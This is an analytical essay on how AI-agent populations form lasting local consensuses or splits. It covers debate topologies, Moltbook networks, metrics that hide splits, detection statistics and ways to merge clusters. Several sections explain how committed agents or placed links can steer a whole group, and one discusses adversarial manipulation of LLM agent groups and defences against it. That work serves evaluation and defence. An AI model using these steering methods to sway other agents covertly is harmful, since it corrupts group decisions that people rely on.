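In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read some of the others' answers and then revise their own. This setup meets the first two conditions, but whether the links between agents form lasting clusters depends on the design.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, describes many arrangements, including chains, rings, stars, trees and sparse networks, as well as systems in which separate groups debate and a judge combines their results. *PEAR* (2026) mentions an earlier design that divides agents into subgroups to reduce the number of tokens they have to read. Subgroups are the closest of these arrangements to planted clusters. If they exchange nothing during the debate, r is zero and each subgroup can settle on its own answer. A judge who reads every group's result will at least see any disagreement.

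Local agreement can also survive on a ring, which has no dense clusters. Suppose each agent reads only the agents on its left and right, and keeps its answer if they disagree with each other. Any two adjacent agents with the same answer will then keep it forever, because each always has a neighbour that agrees with it. Real agents make errors, so the borders between answers would move over time.

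Some results from short debates fit this picture. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten Qwen2.5-7B agents answered hard exam questions while each read between two and nine peers. After three rounds, agreement within the group was 81.6% when each agent read two peers and 90.1% when each read all nine. Agents that read two peers tended to converge on different wrong answers, while those in the fully connected group were more likely to share one.

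Most of the agreement didn't require contact, though. Agents that revised their answers alone reached 81.0% agreement, almost the same as those reading two peers. Since they all ran the same model, they often gave the same answer anyway. The agents working alone were also more accurate (66.7% versus 60.7%).

Other designs deliberately prevent stable neighbourhoods. *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (2025) compared a fully connected network, a ring, a small-world network and a network whose links are all redrawn every round. The redrawn network had the highest accuracy and the lowest communication cost on several tasks. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) also argues that random peers are a cost-efficient choice, and contrasts them with a ring in which each agent always reads the same peers. If developers adopt random peers to save money,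 they will also make lasting local consensuses much less likely.

### Communities on Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-like social platform for AI agents, which write posts and comments in communities called submolts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) builds a network from this activity by drawing a link from each commenter to the post's author, and from each replying agent to the agent it answers.

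Studies of such networks find communities but disagree about how distinct they are. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found a few large communities with links between them. It measured their separation by modularity, the fraction of links inside communities minus the fraction expected if the same agents had linked at random. Moltbook's modularity was well above that of randomly rewired networks in which every agent kept the same number of links. The comparison is needed because community-finding algorithms search for high modularity and find some modularity even in random networks.

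*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a modularity of 0.352 and interprets it as a fairly weak division. The reported density and links per agent imply a network of about 380 agents, a tiny part of the platform.

To compare this with the thresholds for a split, we need the cross-link share. If a network has C communities of equal size, then

cross-link share = 1 − 1/C − modularity.

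With a modularity of 0.352, the share of links that leave their community would be about 15% for two communities (r = 0.17), 45% for five (r = 0.81) and 55% for ten (r = 1.2). A network with this modularity could therefore be one where a two-way split survives under 2-Choices or one where most links leave their community. With more than two communities, a community can tolerate more outside links if the neighbouring communities disagree with one another, but 55% is still a large share.

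*MoltGraph* (2026) covers 11,874 agents over 30 days and reports average clustering coefficients between 0.61 and 0.75, compared with 0.109 in the smaller network. Much of this gap is probably due to how each study defines a link. For example, a study that links all agents active in the same place will automatically produce many closed triangles.

In the same data, 97–99% of the network forms a single connected component. The top 1% of agents account for 46–65% of total betweenness, depending on how the network is constructed, so much of the contact between communities passes through a few agents. If those agents all promote the same answer, they could push many communities towards it at once.

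A reply network may also be a poor guide to influence, because agents can read posts without answering them and a comment doesn't show whether its author changed its mind. Agents also seldom seem to revise their views repeatedly within a thread. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers 6,159 agents, found that most threads were either very short or had many direct replies but little back-and-forth. Agents could still pick up habits from a community over many separate threads.

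Link structure can't show whether Moltbook's communities have developed different local norms. A researcher could choose a practice found across the platform, such as labelling a certain kind of post, and check whether agents do it differently in different communities. Differences in topic or in the underlying models could produce the same pattern, so the researcher would also need to follow agents that join a new community and see whether they adopt its convention.

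## What whole-population scores miss and how to detect a split

Evaluations of agent groups usually reduce all the answers to one or two scores. Suppose all 50 agents in team A answer yes, all 50 in team B answer no, and each agent has 20 links to teammates and 2 to the other team. Several common scores then have the same value as they would if the whole population agreed, or if every agent flipped a coin each round.

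| Score | Full split | Global consensus on yes | Every agent flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, if yes is right | 50% | 100% | About 50% |
| Population mean (share of yes) | 50% | 100% | About 50% |
| One final majority vote | Tie | Yes | Close to a tie |
| Ten agents sampled from team A | 10 yes | 10 yes | About 5 yes |
| Share of yes averaged over many runs | 50% | 50%, if each answer wins half the runs | 50% |
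| Agents that change their answer next round | None, under full majority | None | About 50 |
| Pairwise success (linked agents that match) | 91% | 100% | About 50% |

### Accuracy, averages and votes

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while the pattern of agreement changes a lot. In Saab and Abdallah's exam-question experiment, average accuracy was between 33.3% and 34.1% under all four ways of pairing agents. But with similarity-based pairing, all six agents agreed on the right answer in 8% of runs and on the same wrong answer in 18%. With random pairing, the figures were 14% and 28%.

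Scoring a group's combined answer can also hide disagreement. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) gave each of six agents one fact about a company's staffing needs and took the median of their proposals as the group's decision. When agents explained their proposals to each other, the median was accurate in 164 of 240 runs, but in 72 of those the agents still disagreed by more than one worker on at least one role. When they exchanged only numbers, 38 runs ended in agreement, 37 of them on a wrong plan. Gao therefore reports accuracy and agreement separately, along with how often a group achieves both.

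With numerical answers, the mean may be a value that no agent holds. If one of two equal-sized teams estimates that a job will take 3 days and the other estimates 10, the mean is 6.5. If the job then takes 7 days, the population would look accurate even though every agent was at least three days off.

The standard deviation is more useful because it is at its maximum in a full split (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). But it is just as high if 50 yes answers and 50 no answers are scattered at random across the network. It can also miss a split between moderate opinions. For two equal clusters that each agree internally, the standard deviation is half the gap between them. If one cluster gave a claim a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6, the standard deviation would be 0.1. That is below Dhayalkar's cutoff of 0.12, so the population would count as agreeing even though the two clusters would answer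 a yes-or-no question differently.

A majority vote hides the split completely if the clusters differ in size. If all 60 members of team A said yes and all 40 members of team B said no, yes would win every vote by 60 to 40. A well-mixed population with 60% yes would give the same result, although its minority would soon switch to yes under a majority rule.

Sampling from one team makes a split look like global consensus. An evaluator might do this unknowingly, for example by reading the logs of a single server or project. Asking agents how much agreement they see doesn't reveal the split either, because nearly all of an agent's neighbours share its answer.

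### Averaging over runs and waiting for stability

Repeating the experiment helps only if the evaluator looks at each run separately. Suppose one run in ten ends in a full split and the other nine in global consensus. Average pairwise success is then 99.1%, which looks like consensus with a little noise.

Yazici and colleagues report an average final standard deviation of 0.083 on a 0-to-1 scale and call the disagreement almost negligible. The average would be the same if five runs in six ended in perfect agreement and the sixth in a full split. That mixture is unlikely here, because it would take about 2,000 runs to bring the standard error down to the 0.004 they report. A histogram of the final standard deviations would show whether any runs ended in a split.

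The average time to consensus can mislead even more. Castelló, Toivonen and colleagues (2007), in *Anomalous lifetime distributions and topological traps in ordering dynamics*, simulated agents on networks with communities. In one model, an agent can hold answer A, B or both, and must hold both before switching from one to the other. Some runs moved steadily towards consensus, while others got stuck for long periods with different answers in different communities. The share of runs still without consensus at time t fell as t^(−1.3), so about 5% of the runs unfinished at any late time were still unfinished at ten times that time. The average therefore describes neither the quick runs nor the stuck ones. Under the voter rule, by contrast, the share fell exponentially and the average was a fair summary.

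How often runs got stuck also varied between networks generated by the same procedure. Castelló and colleagues found that these networks had the same distribution of community sizes, and they couldn't use the available statistics to tell networks with many traps from those with few. An experimenter should therefore repeat the runs on several generated networks as well as with several random seeds.

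Stability over time may not distinguish a split from a global consensus, because agents that sometimes err keep changing answers in both, and the rates can be close. For agents that follow the tanh curve with β = 3, about 1.6% of answers would change per round in a split at r = 0.1, compared with 0.5% in a global consensus. An observer who doesn't know the model's error rate could easily mistake one for the other.

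Stopping a run as soon as everyone agrees is unreliable too. Saab and Abdallah ran 72 populations of Qwen2.5-14B agents that had memory and weren't restricted to similar partners. All 72 populations reached full agreement and later lost it, and only 31 were in agreement at the end.

### Why 98% pairwise success can still be a split

Pairwise success looks like a better measure because it uses the network. In a full split, though, every link inside a cluster joins two agents that match, and only the cross-links fail. If all links are equally active,

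pairwise success = 1 − (cross-links / all links).

The two teams have 1,100 links, 100 of which cross, so pairwise success is 90.9%. Under a success criterion of 0.98, they would count as having reached consensus if fewer than 2% of links crossed. With 1,000 links inside the teams, this allows at most 20 between them, or one for every five agents. Two teams that communicate through a few shared channels could easily have so few links between them.

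The criterion is much easier to pass if the dissenting cluster is small. Suppose one cluster of 50 agents in a population of 1,000 disagrees with everyone else. Each agent has 22 links, and each member of the cluster has 2 of its links outside it. Only 100 of the 11,000 links then join agents with different answers, so pairwise success is 99.1%. Such a cluster could last, because two outside links per agent is below the 3-Majority limit against a fixed majority. Reporting each agent's success rate instead of the average would help detect the split, since the rate for members of the dissenting cluster is only 91%.

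On very small networks, a strict criterion can detect a split because each link makes up a large share of the total. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks have 16 agents and 24 links, so if the two agents joined by a single bridge disagree, the share of links in agreement is 23/24, or 0.958. This falls short of a criterion of 0.98 but meets one of 0.95, which would miss the split.

In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's results, pairwise success did not differ significantly between the more and less clustered networks (p = 0.28), but the number of letters still in use differed greatly. The F statistic for that difference was 225.5, where a value near 1 would suggest that the type of network made no difference. They warn that metrics based on pairwise interactions "can mask systemic disagreement at the population level".

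Passaro and colleagues' findings of consensus stand because they applied the 0.98 criterion to networks without planted clusters. On a fully connected network, 98% of pairs can match only if about 99% of agents give the same answer. On their random networks with four neighbours per agent, any large group has many links to the rest. A standard bound from spectral graph theory implies that splitting such a network in half cuts at least 6.7% of its links, and that no minority larger than about 8% of agents could disagree with the rest while 98% of links match. Meeting the same criterion would be much weaker evidence of consensus on a network with planted clusters.

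If answers lie on a scale, a population can be divided even when no two linked agents disagree by much. Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026), in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, placed 50 agents in a ring and asked them to estimate the time of day of an event. Each agent saw the estimates of the nearest five or seven agents on either side. In all 20 runs with GPT-5-mini at low or medium reasoning effort, the estimates went once around the clock over a full circuit of the ring. Adjacent agents' estimates differed by about half an hour on average, while those of agents on opposite sides of the ring differed by about twelve hours.

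The setup favoured this outcome because the agents' starting estimates were already arranged around the clock and the prompt told them to give equal weight to their own estimate and their neighbours'. When Hirota and colleagues rewired the links at random without changing how many neighbours each agent had, all 25 runs ended in global agreement. Across the study, 90 runs had almost equally strong local agreement everywhere, but 36 of those had no common answer.

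### Scores that do register a split

Counting the answers still in use works well for detecting a split if agents choose from many options. *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* simulated a naming game on fully linked groups joined by single links. The number of words in use stayed equal to the number of groups for a long time. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert apply the same idea when they count letters in their experiment.

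With only two options, the count of answers is less informative because it is 2 whether the population is fully split, disordered or has a single dissenter. Counting only answers held by a minimum share of agents, such as 5%, would exclude stray dissenters but would not distinguish a split from disorder.

Dhayalkar's polarization test registers an even split, but it would miss the cluster of 50 in a population of 1,000, because 5% is well below the test's 20% minimum for each camp. Saab and Abdallah's match score compares all pairs of agents instead of only linked ones, so having few links between camps doesn't inflate it. When the two teams split fully, the score is 49.5%, compared with 90.9% for linked pairs. But it would also be 49.5% if the fifty yes answers were scattered at random. These scores show that a population disagrees, but an evaluator still needs to check whether the disagreement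 follows the network's clusters.

### Comparing answers with the network

Four statistics clearly separate a split from a disordered population, even when the overall share of yes answers is almost the same.

A split can be detected by comparing agreement within clusters to agreement between them. Agreement within clusters is the share of same-cluster pairs of agents that give the same answer, and agreement between clusters is the same share for pairs from different clusters. In a split, agreement is high within clusters and low between them, whereas in a global consensus both are high.

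**Between-cluster share of variance.** For two equal clusters with yes shares x_A and x_B and an overall yes share of p, this is

(x_A − x_B)² / (4p(1 − p)).

It is 1 in a full split and close to 0 if the clusters have the same mix of answers.

**Answer assortativity.** Let a be the share of links whose two ends match, and e = p² + (1 − p)² the share expected if the answers had nothing to do with the links. If agents have similar numbers of links, assortativity is

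(a − e) / (1 − e).

This is pairwise success corrected for how common each answer is. When two equal clusters each agree fully on a different answer, it equals (1 − r)/(1 + r), which is 0.82 for the two teams.

**Projection on the second eigenvector.** Give every agent a number, then repeatedly replace each number with the average of its neighbours' numbers. Differences between agents fade, and the pattern that fades most slowly is the network's second eigenvector. On a network with two clusters, it is positive in one and negative in the other. Scale its entries v_i so that their squares average 1, and write each answer s_i as +1 for yes or −1 for no. The projection is

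|v_1s_1 + v_2s_2 + … + v_Ns_N| / N.

It is close to 1 in a full split between equal clusters and close to 0 in a global consensus, where the positive and negative entries cancel.

| Statistic | Split (48 yes in A, 3 in B) | Disorder (26 yes in A, 24 in B) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs within teams | 90% | 49% |
| Matching pairs between teams | 10% | 50% |
| Between-team share of variance | 0.81 | 0.002 |
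| Answer assortativity | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| Projection on the second eigenvector | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The assortativity and projection figures assume that links are spread evenly within and between the teams, so a real network would give slightly different values.

To use the first two statistics, an evaluator must know the clusters, for example from an organisation chart or from the links. An evaluator who defines the clusters by the agents' answers will find a perfect split in any population that disagrees. Even with properly defined clusters, the share of variance is usually above zero by chance. If agents in two teams answer by coin flip, it averages 0.01 with 100 agents and 0.11 with ten. The simplest check is to shuffle the answers among the agents a thousand times, recalculate the statistic each time, and count how often it is at least as high as the real value.

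Assortativity can be computed from the agents' answers and links without knowing the clusters. In the population of 1,000 with a dissenting cluster of 50, pairwise success was 99.1%, which makes the split easy to miss. If the 50 dissenters were scattered at random, only 90.5% of links would match, so assortativity is 0.90. Assortativity can also be high in a network without clusters, for instance while patches of agreement are still growing on a grid.

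The second eigenvector can show whether the network has clusters. Its eigenvalue, the factor by which its pattern shrinks in each round of averaging, is about 0.82 for the two teams and roughly 0.42 for a random network with 22 links per agent. The method also works for Hirota and colleagues' ring, where two patterns fade equally slowly and together describe estimates that go once around the clock. It is less reliable on networks with a few poorly connected agents, because the slowest pattern may only separate those agents from everyone else. With more than two clusters, an evaluator needs several eigenvectors.

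Castelló and colleagues measured the overlap of links between neighbours who disagree. A link's overlap is roughly the fraction of neighbours that its two ends share, which is high inside a community and low between communities. In their voter simulations, the average overlap of disagreeing links fell to about 80% of the network's average, and in the model where agents can hold both answers it fell below 70%, so borders between answers tended to follow borders between communities. For the two teams as generated, overlap is about 0.22 for a link between teammates and 0.04 for a cross-link. If the teams split fully, every disagreeing link would be a cross-link, so the drop in overlap would be much larger.

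Hirota and colleagues recommend reporting local agreement as well as global agreement. With yes counted as +1 and no as −1, their global measure is the absolute value of the population's average answer. Their local measure is the same value computed for each agent and its neighbours, then averaged over all agents. Both measures are 1 when everyone agrees. When the two teams each agree internally but give opposite answers, the global measure is 0 and the local measure is 0.83. When agents answer by coin flip, the measures are about 0.08 and 0.17, respectively.

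Agents may also split by a trait such as their model rather than by their position in the network. In one of Saab and Abdallah's mixed populations, ten agents repeatedly split by model family, with eight using one label and two using another. This happened even when the program paired agents at random, so comparing answers with network position would not have revealed the split. Calculating the between-group share of variance with agents grouped by model, by prompt and by data source, as well as by cluster, would reveal this kind of split.

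### Finding clusters from answers alone

Sometimes an evaluator can see the agents' answers but not who reads whom. Cruciani and colleagues prove that repeated runs can then reveal the clusters. The procedure is:

1. Start every agent with a coin flip and let the population follow the 2-Choices rule for order log n rounds, where n is the size of each of two equal clusters.
2. Record each agent's final answer.
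3. Repeat this in order log n independent runs, so that each agent ends up with a list of answers, such as yes, no, no, yes.
4. Put two agents in the same cluster if their lists match in every run.

The theorem uses the same conditions as their result on how splits form, including a cross-link share of at most order 1/√n. It guarantees that two agents' lists match if the agents are in the same cluster and differ if they are not, except for at most some power of log n pairs. One stray agent would mismatch with every other agent in its cluster, so it is probably safer to apply this limit to the number of agents than to the number of pairs.

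The first part of the proof shows that the two clusters' lists are very likely to differ. Each run ends in a split with probability at least γ, a positive constant, and one split is enough to make the lists differ. The chance that none of ℓ runs ends in a split is at most (1 − γ)^ℓ, which falls like a power of 1/n if ℓ is proportional to log n. The second part shows that each cluster almost certainly reaches near-unanimity in every run, whether or not the other cluster chooses the same answer, so members of the same cluster keep matching.

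If half of all runs end in a split, ten runs leave about a one in a thousand chance that the two clusters have identical lists. The two teams of 50 would need more runs, because under 3-Majority at r = 0.1 only about one run in ten would end in a split. It would take 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one split. Requiring a match in every run is also too strict for agents that sometimes dissent, so a practical version would count how often each pair matches and group the agents that match most often.

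If language-model agents all share a strong preference for yes, both clusters will answer yes in every run and their lists will be the same. The method therefore needs a question on which the model is nearly neutral, and agents that start each run with empty memories. An evaluator could use many different neutral questions instead of repeating one, which should work equally well if the agents discuss each question separately.

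### How many agents to ask

Reading every answer may be too expensive in a large population. If a dissenting cluster makes up a fraction φ of the agents, the number of randomly chosen agents needed for a 95% chance of including at least one of its members is

k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − φ),

rounded up, or about 3/φ for small clusters. A cluster with 5% of the agents requires 59, and one with 1% requires 299. The size of the population hardly matters unless it is small. Among 100 agents, 45 are enough to find a cluster of five. A full split into halves is much easier to find, because six random agents will include both answers about 97% of the time.

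Sampling links is much less efficient than sampling random pairs of agents. In the population of 1,000 with a dissenting cluster of 50, an evaluator would have to check about 330 random links for a 95% chance of finding a disagreement. About 30 random pairs, linked or not, would be enough. A monitoring system that compares agents only when they interact therefore checks the pairs least likely to disagree.

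A single dissenter may have made an error rather than belong to a dissenting cluster, so the next step is to ask its neighbours. In a cluster like those in the example, about 20 of the dissenter's 22 neighbours will share its answer, while few or none of an isolated dissenter's neighbours will. Asking five neighbours is usually enough to distinguish the two cases.

If the clusters are known, the evaluator should sample from each one instead of from the whole population. With 20 clusters of equal size, asking three agents in each takes 60 questions, about as many as the random sample needed to detect a 5% cluster. This method always covers every cluster, and the majority answer of the three will rarely be wrong if nearly all agents in the cluster agree.

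## What makes disagreeing clusters merge

If nobody intervenes, a split between large clusters can last longer than any job. A designer can end it sooner by adding links between the clusters, changing which agents read which, or adding agents that always keep the same answer. How much change is needed depends on the update rule and on where the new links or agents go. The merged clusters may still agree on a wrong answer.

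### Adding links between the clusters

Suppose two teams of 50 agents hold opposite answers, and each agent has 12 links to teammates. The number of outside links per agent that will end the split is 12 times the highest r at which a split survives, rounded up.

| Update rule | Outside links per agent | Links between the teams |
|---|---|---|
| 3-Majority | 2 | 100 |
| 2-Choices | 3 | 150 |
| Tanh curve, β = 2.2 | 4 | 200 |
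| Tanh curve, β = 3 | 5 | 250 |
| Full majority | 13 | 650 |

The teams have 600 internal links in total, and merging them takes between 100 and slightly more than 600 links from one team to the other. If each agent has two outside links, 3-Majority teams that start unanimous on different answers would need roughly 20 rounds to agree. Both answers are equally likely to win because the links are symmetric between the teams.

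Under full majority, teams with 13 outside links per agent merge only if agents update one at a time. If all agents update at the same time, the teams swap answers every round, like the writers and reviewers in the earlier example.

Removing links inside the teams also makes them merge, since only the ratio of inside to outside links matters. If each 3-Majority agent has one outside link, the teams stop holding different answers once agents have fewer than seven links to teammates. Having fewer links also gives agents less to read.

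Under full majority, a designer who wants team B's answer to win can convert team A with far fewer links by placing them unevenly. An agent in team A with 13 links to team B switches immediately. Once a quarter of team A has switched, a typical teammate sees about three of its 12 neighbours inside the team giving B's answer, so seven links to team B are enough to switch it too. Once more than half have switched, the rest follow without any outside links. Giving each agent only as many links as it needs when its turn comes converts the whole team with about 175 links, compared with 650 spread evenly. Real networks would need some extra links, because the share of an agent's neighbours that have switched won't exactly match the share of the whole team.

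### Changing who reads whom

A designer can also keep the number of links the same and have agents sometimes sample a random member of the whole population. If a share w of an agent's samples are random, half of those come from the other team, so its cross-link share rises from c to (1 − w)c + w/2. For two teams with r = 0.1, the split between them fails when the share of random samples reaches about 8% under 3-Majority, 24% under 2-Choices and 43% for agents that follow the tanh curve with β = 3.

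Giving agents new neighbours does not help clusters merge if r stays the same. The 3-Majority and 2-Choices thresholds depend on how often an agent samples each team, not on which members it samples. The split would survive just as well if a program gave every agent 20 new teammates and 2 new outsiders to read each round.

It can even make agreement harder if the new links depend on the agents' answers. *Consensus on Dynamic Stochastic Block Models* (2022) studies full majority on networks where agents who currently agree are more likely to be linked than agents who disagree. The blocks are therefore the current camps, and an agent that changes its answer also changes its block. The paper proves very different results for two ways of redrawing the links:

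- **Every link is new each round.** The population always reaches consensus eventually. Even a lead of one agent gives an answer an advantage that doesn't vanish as the population grows. But if the lead is small, consensus takes a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the population.
- **Only the links of agents that have just changed their answer are new.** If nobody changes in some round, the network stays the same and the process stops. Large populations usually stop with both answers still in use, unless one answer starts with a very large lead, in which case it wins within three rounds.

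In the first case, the network doesn't depend on earlier rounds, so the next round depends only on how many agents currently hold each answer. Random fluctuations can therefore eventually lead all agents to the same answer. In the second case, if agents who disagree are a tenth as likely to be linked as agents who agree, an answer must start with about 91% of the population to win.

In populations of language models, fixed links also correlate neighbours' later choices, because two agents that interact repeatedly remember the same exchanges. Passaro and colleagues removed this correlation by reshuffling all the links before every interaction, which usually sped up consensus.

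In one case, though, reshuffling links prevented consensus. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never reach consensus in a large, fully connected population. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, every run reached consensus, typically within 64 to 79 rounds, but no run did when the links were reshuffled. For "more" and "less", 200 agents took 188,700 rounds on average to reach consensus when everyone could interact, and 87 rounds with four fixed neighbours. Pairs of neighbours can settle on a word together and pass it on, whereas agents that keep meeting new partners cannot.

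### How the number of partners affects speed and outcome

Passaro and colleagues took their response rules from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. They tested fully connected networks, random networks with four neighbours per agent, and two kinds of network in which agents have unequal numbers of neighbours, one of which has large hubs. They ran each combination of model, word pair, network and population size either 300 or 1,000 times.

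Three of the four models reached consensus more slowly when agents had fewer neighbours. The largest slowdown was for QwQ agents choosing between "she" and "he", who took 12.2 times as long with four neighbours as in a fully connected population. With 16 neighbours, no QwQ word pair took more than 1.8 times as long, so most of the delay disappears well before the population is fully connected. Llama agents showed no consistent pattern, and for three word pairs they reached consensus faster with fewer neighbours.

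In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with fully connected populations of 1,000, and in all runs with larger ones. With four neighbours per agent, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and all runs with 100,000. The reversal became stronger in larger populations, so chance doesn't explain it. Changing the links to help agents reach consensus can therefore also change which word they choose.

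Because none of these networks has planted clusters, the slowdowns say little about how many extra links would merge two teams that already disagree.

### When a dense core holds one answer

One cluster can be more influential than another. In many social and economic networks, a small, densely linked core is surrounded by a larger periphery with fewer links. Cruciani and colleagues prove what happens under 2-Choices when the core starts with one answer and the periphery with the other.

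The outcome depends on two ratios. Dominance is the number of links a periphery agent has to the core, divided by its links to the rest of the periphery. Robustness is the number of links a core agent has inside the core, divided by its links to the periphery. The critical value for dominance is

(√2 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.207.

This ratio is equivalent to the 2-Choices limit against a fixed majority, a cross-link share of 17.2%. A periphery agent with 12 links to other periphery agents would therefore need three links to the core to exceed it. Above the limit, the core's answer spreads to nearly all of the periphery within order log n rounds, provided the core is robust enough that none of its members switch in that time. Below it, the periphery keeps its answer for longer than any polynomial number of rounds, although individual agents keep switching.

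The critical value doesn't depend on the core's size. Even if the core is a small fraction of the population, its answer can prevail as long as enough of what periphery agents read comes from the core.

Cruciani and colleagues also simulated 2-Choices on 70 real networks of roughly 800 to a million nodes, including social networks, road maps and web pages. They identified each core by repeatedly extracting the densest part of the network, until the core had at most half of all link ends. They ran each network 50 times and declared near-consensus if nodes sharing one answer had more than 95% of the link ends.

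The simulations showed the same two outcomes, but a dominance of about 0.5 separated them best. Above that threshold, 81% of cases ended in near-consensus, while 86% of those below it stayed split until the simulation stopped. Cruciani and colleagues offer three reasons for the higher threshold: some core agents did switch, which weakened the core's influence; real networks are less regular than the theorem requires; and the simulations had a time limit, so some runs counted as splits might have merged later.

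When the network reached near-consensus, it was usually on the core's answer, even though the periphery had at least as many link ends. Under the voter rule, two camps with equal numbers of link ends are equally likely to win, so dense internal links give the core an advantage that its number of link ends doesn't explain.

One network of about 1,200 blogs stayed split in all 50 runs, even though its dominance was 1.57. Its size matches the political blog network that Abbe used. If it is the same network, the split probably ran between the two political camps. Each camp would contain part of the core and part of the periphery, and a divided core can't unite a population.

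### Agents that never change their answer

*The Naming Game in Social Networks* (Lu, Korniss and Szymanski, 2010) is the clearest test of committed agents on a network with real communities. It simulates a naming game on a friendship network of 1,127 students at a linked high school and middle school. In this version, an agent can hold several words at once, and when it hears a word it already has, it drops the others.

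After 10,000 time steps, 55% of runs still had three words in use, 35% had two and 10% had reached consensus. The groups using different words matched the division between the schools and, among the high-school students, a racial division in friendships. On an artificial network with the same size, number of links and average clustering coefficient but no communities, the agents always reached consensus.

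Lu and colleagues then took the state with three words and committed some agents to one of them. When they chose the agents with the most friends, about 1% of the population (12 agents) was enough to bring everyone to that word. Committing more agents sped up the merge until about 3% were committed, and adding more after that made almost no difference. Randomly chosen agents were much less effective.

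A weak signal to every agent also led to consensus. On each turn, an agent adopted the promoted word with a small probability and otherwise played as usual. Even very small probabilities were enough. If the designer can reach the whole population, an announcement may take less effort than recruiting committed agents.

For two teams of 50 with r = 0.1, we can calculate how many committed agents team B needs before it switches to team A's answer:

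| Update rule | Committed agents needed in team B |
|---|---|
| 3-Majority | 2 |
| 2-Choices | 5 |
| Tanh curve, β = 3 | About 9 |
| Full majority | 23 |

All of the committed agents have to be in team B. Committing members of team A to the answer they already give has almost no effect, so a designer who chose agents at random from both teams would need about twice as many. These figures are averages for large teams, and a team of 50 could switch answers by chance with fewer committed agents.

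Passaro and colleagues measured the same kind of tipping point for language models. They started 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word and committed some of them to the other. The critical mass is the smallest committed share that makes at least half of the runs switch. These are the medians across all models and word pairs:

| Position of committed agents | Network with large hubs | Network with more equal numbers of links |
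|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

The figures for the network with large hubs are much closer together if we count links instead of agents. Its best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they account for about 16% of all link ends. The least-connected 35% have four or five links each and account for 16–18%. The outcome seems to depend on how often other agents meet a committed one. On a clustered network, those meetings would also have to happen in the cluster that disagrees.

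The committed share needed varied widely around these medians, depending on the model and the word. GPT-4o agents gave up their preferred word when 17% of a fully connected population was committed to the alternative, but only 12% was needed when each agent had four neighbours. For Llama agents, the share rose from 24% in the fully connected population to 31% with four neighbours. Some agreements among Llama agents broke down with no committed agents, because the model was biased against the agreed word. QwQ agents kept three of their preferred words until more than 95% of the population was committed to the alternative.

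In Dhayalkar's simulations, committed agents mostly prevented agreement and barely moved the average opinion. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Dhayalkar chose committed agents without regard to their position and committed at most 10%, below the 16% median for random placement. The agents in these simulations also read one neighbour at a time and had no reward for matching.

A single committed agent can be enough to merge disagreeing clusters if the others just average what they read. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) models groups of language-model agents with the Friedkin–Johnsen rule from social science. An agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its original belief, its current opinion and its neighbours' opinions. The weight on the original belief, γ, is called stubbornness.

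Consider ten agents who all read one another and give no weight to their own current opinion. One never moves from 1, and the other nine start at 0. Solving the rule for the point where opinions stop changing gives

final opinion of the other nine = (1 − γ)/(1 + 8γ).

If γ is 0, the nine end up at 1, in full agreement with the committed agent. They stop at 0.5 if γ is 0.1, and at about 0.2 if γ is 0.3. A little stubbornness therefore protects a group well, but it also preserves honest disagreements. With γ = 0.1 and r = 0.1, two teams that start with opposite opinions would permanently keep about 38% of the original gap.

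Abedini and colleagues conclude that larger groups and more stubborn agents are harder to manipulate, but that larger groups require more resources and stubbornness makes consensus harder to reach. They propose instead that agents adjust how much they trust each neighbour during the discussion, and report that this limited an adversary's influence while preserving cooperation. In a network with two clusters, this defence could keep the clusters from agreeing. An agent that learned to distrust neighbours who disagree with it would distrust the other cluster first, which would lower the effective r.

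It is also uncertain how well the rule describes language models in general. Abedini and colleagues found a close match on star-shaped and fully connected networks, but Probine and colleagues found that including agents' starting opinions hardly improved their predictions.

### When a merge spreads the wrong answer

For an arbitrary convention, such as how to name files, it doesn't matter which answer wins, and the only drawbacks of merging are the extra links and the work of switching. For a factual question, a merge can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If one team is right and the other wrong, and each is equally likely to win, a merge leaves the expected accuracy at 50% but removes the visible disagreement.

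If the two clusters instead stay separate until both have answered, and someone checks the facts whenever their answers differ, the gain depends on where the clusters get their evidence. The table assumes clusters of 25 agents, individual accuracy of 60% and a check that always finds the right answer. As in the earlier example, notes are helpful half the time and misleading the other half.

| Evidence | Clusters disagree | Both are wrong | Right after a merge that either side is equally likely to win | Right if someone checks disagreements |
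|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 26% | 2% | 85% | 98% |
| Each cluster has its own notes | 49% | 18% | 58% | 82% |
| Both share the same notes | 13% | 36% | 58% | 64% |

Checking helps most when each cluster has its own notes, because disagreement then often reveals that one set is misleading. If both clusters share the same notes, most errors lead them to the same wrong answer, so nobody checks. A shared model bias has the same effect. In Dhayalkar's simulations, populations of the two smallest Qwen models ended with the same average belief whether they started at 30% or 70%, so we could learn almost nothing about the evidence from agreement between clusters running those models.

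El and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, agents with the right answer can be more influential than the rest, so chance doesn't always decide which answer prevails when clusters merge.

A designer can get some of both benefits by controlling when the clusters merge. The clusters first answer separately, then someone compares their answers and investigates any disagreement. The designer then announces the verified answer to everyone. Under 3-Majority with r = 0.1, the cluster that was wrong would eventually switch even if its agents each followed the announcement only 3% of the time and otherwise kept copying their neighbours.
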